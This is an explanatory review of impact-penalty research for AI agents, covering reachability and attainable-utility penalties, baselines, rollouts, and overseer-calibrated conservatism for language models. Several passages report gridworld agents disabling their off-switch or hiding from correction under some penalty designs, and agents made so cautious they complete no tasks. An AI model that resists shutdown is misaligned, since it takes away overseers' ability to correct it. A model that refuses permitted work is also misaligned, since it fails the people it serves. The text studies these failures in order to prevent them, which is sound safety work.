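
d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = average over all states s of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Suppose a room has 40 possible states (the numbers here are invented), and the agent could reach all of them in the baseline. Pushing the box to one side puts 4 of them permanently out of reach, and pushing it into the corner puts 30 out of reach. If we ignore how long each journey takes, relative reachability gives 4/40 = 0.1 for the side push and 30/40 = 0.75 for the corner push. This difference gives the agent a reason to take the longer route, which it did in the experiment with all three baselines.

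Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, ask instead how well the agent could still pursue a variety of goals. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less, that the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty is

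Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent receives the task reward minus λ times the penalty, after dividing the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). The method's name is attainable utility preservation. In the following invented example, a household robot can walk round a vase or straight through it.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Walk round the vase | Walk through the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
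| Put flowers in the vase | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reach the window | 8 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Sort the books | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total difference from doing nothing | 0 | 0.1 | 10.2 |

The first column adds up to 20. With λ = 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used by default, the penalty for walking round the vase is 0.67 × 0.1/20, or about 0.003. The penalty for walking through it is 0.67 × 10.2/20, or about 0.34. The robot will therefore take the detour even if that loses it 0.05 of its task reward.

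The auxiliary goals in the experiments were random, unlike these, which seem to have been chosen with the vase in mind. Turner and colleagues had expected that what helps or hinders one goal often does the same to many others, as spilled paint spoils most plans for a factory floor. Their results support this, since the agent avoided side effects with as few as five random goals. The designers hope the agent will therefore also protect the goal they had in mind but failed to write down.

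The penalty counts gains as well as losses, even though nobody minds if the agent becomes better at what people want. Turner and colleagues included gains because of the off-switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals after doing nothing, so avoiding shutdown would be a large gain. A penalty on losses alone would let the agent hide from the people trying to correct it. Krakovna and colleagues likewise found that, with the inaction baseline, agents disabled the off-switch if the refined measures counted only losses and left it alone if they counted all changes. They add that counting gains makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

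Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds. The agent has to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person who is pacing, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. They also changed one design choice at a time.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
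| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| The same, with start-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| The same, with inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| The same, counting only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

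The vase failure is another case of offsetting, and the pallet failure is another case of interference. Relative reachability did worse than attainable utility, but here it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with their own design choices. The experiments by Krakovna and colleagues described above come from a later version of their paper, in which they adopt the stepwise baseline. So the baseline seems to have mattered more in these worlds than the choice between the two refined measures.

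In all but one of these worlds, λ also has a natural scale. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty then equals the number it is divided by, so the division gives 1 and the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein thought the same procedure unsafe for μ. Their objection still applies when designers know where to start, because a single reduction may skip the safe range.

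### Effects that arrive later

Comparing one action with one null action can miss almost all of an action's effect. Turner and colleagues show this with an auxiliary goal that gives one point for every step the agent is still running. The agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth γ/(1 − γ) = 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference between these values, which is 1. If the agent had compared itself with an agent that actually shuts down, the penalty would have been 250. A version of the method that made only this single-step comparison failed the off-switch test.

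The remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent uses a model of the world to imagine two futures. In one it takes the action and then does nothing for a while, and in the other it does nothing from the start. It compares the two at the end. If the action disables the off-switch, the agent is still running in the first future but has shut down in the second, so the penalty is large. The successful agent in the table used rollouts that ended at step nine.

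A rollout that stops at a fixed time misses whatever happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the two futures at every later step, giving distant steps less weight. Their method also penalizes an agent for putting somebody's vase on a conveyor belt. A comparison without rollouts would never do so, because the vase is still intact when the agent puts it there, and by the time it breaks, a broken vase is already the default outcome.

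Rollouts still don't give the agent a reason to prevent harm that it has already set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go from a house to a shop. It can leave only by the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for opening the door because the rollout includes the broken vase. Once it is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the broken vase is now part of the baseline. The agent receives no further penalty for walking away and gains nothing by turning back to close the door. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the agent would even be penalized for closing the door, because an intact vase now differs from the baseline.

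With the inaction baseline, the agent compares its world with one in which it never left home and the vase is intact, so it closes the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the null action from the beginning after all. Closing the door is a kind of offsetting, since the agent undoes its own earlier action, but people want this kind, and the stepwise baseline removes it along with the unwanted kind.

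Krakovna and colleagues suggest letting the task reward make the distinction. In the vase test, the agent received its points for taking the vase off the belt. If it earned points for every step on which the vase is intact, it would lose points by putting the vase back. Designers would have to specify which effects belong to the task. They think that is reasonable, because the task reward describes what the agent should do, whereas the penalty was meant to save designers from listing everything it should not do.

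Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps at a time and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for that period. A robot that fetches groceries would then close the door behind it, provided the plan covers the whole errand. The comparison still misses effects that arrive after the period ends, and within the period the agent may offset some things it shouldn't. Naiff and Goel think offsetting soon after an action may not do much harm. Reversing something the agent did years ago could be much worse, because people will have made decisions that depend on it.

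### Keeping future tasks possible

The main proposal in the 2020 paper derives the penalty from a simple thought. A broken vase matters because somebody may later want the agent to put flowers in it. So while the agent works on its present task, it also receives a reward for how well it could carry out an unknown task afterwards. Each possible future task is to reach some particular state, and all are equally likely. If N(i) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from where it is, the extra reward is proportional to

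Σ F(i) E[γᴺ⁽ⁱ⁾]

where F(i) is the probability of task i. An agent that breaks the vase loses the reward for every future task in which the vase is whole.

By itself, this makes the agent interfere, because future tasks that need the sushi become impossible once somebody has eaten it. A two-state example shows how strong the incentive to interfere can be. The world moves permanently from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it, and the agent gains by preventing it whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless the future task that needs state 1 is at least a hundred times as likely as the one that needs state 0.

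Krakovna and colleagues solve this with an imaginary second agent that has done nothing from the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents could complete it, and the amount depends on how long the slower agent takes. In a world without chance events, the reward for task i is therefore the smaller of the two agents' rewards. If the person eats the sushi by default, the idle agent can't complete any task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

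The paper also defines interference precisely, which earlier work had not done. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the reward for the present task removed, some policy earns more extra reward than doing nothing. With the second, idle agent in place, no policy can earn more than doing nothing, because the extra reward depends on the smaller of the two agents' numbers, which can't be larger than the idle agent's. The proof covers only worlds without chance events.

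The experiments included versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The agent collects coins and can reach them sooner by pushing boxes into places where they get stuck permanently. With two coins and two boxes, an agent given no extra reward caused two side effects per episode. A reward for being able to return to the starting state made no difference, because collecting a coin already makes that impossible. The future-task reward cut the side effects to zero. With three coins, the exact calculation ran out of memory, but a neural network that approximated it cut the side effects from 3 to about 1. In the sushi test, the agent using the approximation interfered in 64 per cent of episodes without the idle comparison and in 5 per cent with it.

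Chance events make the inaction baseline harder to apply. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should let this happen in that one case and should not break the vase itself in the other nine. If the agent compared only probabilities, as in the noisy-wire design, it could protect the vase from the person and break it itself one time in ten, and the comparison would show no difference. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want the baseline to use the same random events as the actual world, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulation. Doing so requires the same knowledge of the background as Pearl's procedure. So the inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, but in a world with chance events it needs the counterfactual reasoning about the past that the stepwise baseline avoids.

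### Doing nothing on a bend

Both inaction baselines need an action that counts as doing nothing. In a gridworld this is easy, because the agent can stay where it is. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where a driver who does nothing will crash at the next bend. The baseline then includes the crash, so an agent that spills coffee over the seats gets no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled anyway. The stepwise baseline also never penalizes doing nothing, so with a large enough β the agent would prefer to let the car crash. Naiff and Goel note that the same is true of any task that is dangerous to stop abruptly.

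A better null action for the car would be to follow the road, but this is a rule about driving, and designers would need other rules for surgery and air traffic control. Writing each rule is some of the work the penalty was supposed to avoid. The 2020 paper leaves the choice of null action to others, but says it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent isn't responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. This seems right for an agent that has just arrived, but it fits a driver badly, because the driver's earlier actions put the car on the road at that speed.

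Designers could also make handing over to a person the default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy in which an agent may delegate to a human at any step and is compared with one that always delegates. The comparison concerns how well the agent performs, not how much it changes its surroundings, but a car could use the same default if somebody was ready to take the wheel.

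Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent itself can do, rather than what people can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes attainable utility and the future-task method for this. Often it makes little difference, because a broken vase is broken for everyone. But an agent could lock a person in a room and keep the key, and its own options would hardly change. Naiff and Goel describe a related gap that Armstrong found. If the penalty is meant to stop an agent from becoming more powerful, the agent can build a second agent that it doesn't control, and the second agent's powers don't count as its own. A penalty on losing abilities doesn't have this gap, but a very powerful agent can do a lot of damage while keeping all its abilities. A penalty based on a list of facts about the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's air pressures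 and share prices, would count the effects whichever agent caused them.

### Larger worlds and language models

Gridworlds have a few dozen states, but *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. Cells on a grid live or die according to the number of living neighbours, and the agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns but nothing for leaving the green ones alone. The experimenters used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from random exploration. In the one task where new cells appeared at random, the agent with the penalty earned 111 per cent as much reward as the same agent without it and caused 39 per cent as many side effects. In an easier task without new cells, it caused 28 per cent as many side effects and again earned more reward. The results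 were worse in the other two tasks. In one, the penalty removed only a quarter of the side effects, and in the other, the agent still caused 63 per cent of them and earned less reward.

A simple penalty on any change from the starting state led to fewer side effects than the attainable utility penalty in two of the three tasks where the world stood still. In the task with random new cells, the agent with the simple penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. The agent with the attainable utility penalty stopped moving when λ was high enough. The experimenters scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those in a run of the game without the agent, a comparison nobody can make in the real world. So they still judged success against the inaction baseline, though the agent learned from the stepwise one.

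*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) judged the early results promising but found that important problems remained. The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for agents that imagine the consequences of their actions, and penalises only changes for the worse.

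*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly dealt with the side effects of language-model agents during testing, for example by giving an agent simulated tools and looking for risky actions. Other systems check an agent's actions from outside as it works and block any that would be hard to reverse. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also compares actions with a null action, to decide which ones need a price. An action needs one if, compared with the null action, it changes the probable next state of a listed outside system, such as a ledger or a database, and the agent can't undo the change quickly and cheaply by itself. Payments and emails need a price, but the agent's private reasoning doesn't. A contract can specify both the list and the null action, so the parties can agree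 on what counts as doing nothing, but the method protects only the systems on the list.

Training experiments with language models also show how penalties lead to inaction. *RLVP* (2026) penalises rule violations rather than differences from a null action, but the effect resembles that of setting μ too high. An agent trained on the penalty alone completed none of its tasks in any run. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, a penalty on harmful favours made agents somewhat less helpful. The experimenters also tried automatic reports on errors that an agent's earlier changes had caused for others. These reports seemed to let agents keep granting favours but in safer ways.

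The closest recent descendant of attainable utility comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Auxiliary goals are hard to compute for a language model, so they replace them with overseers, which can be smaller models that each give an action a score. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is, qᵢ is overseer i's score, and a₀ is a cautious default such as doing nothing or deferring to somebody. An action that an overseer likes better than the default also raises the penalty, just as gains do in the original method.

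The new part is how they set λ. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes λ to

λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the rate of harm that the designers are willing to accept and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a harmful action (ℓ = 1) raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. The two balance when one action in ten is harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed α, whatever situations the agent meets, if the default action is always harmless and the overseers' scores always distinguish the other actions from it. Designers no longer have to guess λ beforehand. But λ rises only after harm has happened, so the method doesn't answer Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about a single disastrous step.

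They tested it on text adventure games in which people had labelled the unethical choices. Over ten runs of one game, the unconstrained agent made avoidable unethical choices at a rate of 21.5 per cent and earned an average reward of 54. With a target rate of 10 per cent, the agent's rate was 10.9 per cent and its average reward was 49. An agent that always chose the default made no avoidable unethical choices and earned 35. In a software-engineering test, a panel of weaker models also kept the rate of deliberately flawed work near the target, but the agent solved fewer problems than without the constraint.

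The games have no null action, so Overman and Bayati used whichever available action had the fewest ethical violations as the default. Their penalty therefore depends on a prior judgement about what is unethical. In the software test, four different defaults all kept the rate within 1.1 percentage points of the target, which suggests that the choice may not matter much where several safe defaults exist. On the bend, there may be no safe default among the available actions, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply. Overman and Bayati also say that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average. The original reason for penalising impact was to prevent rare catastrophes, such as an AI taking over the world to make sure of one paperclip.
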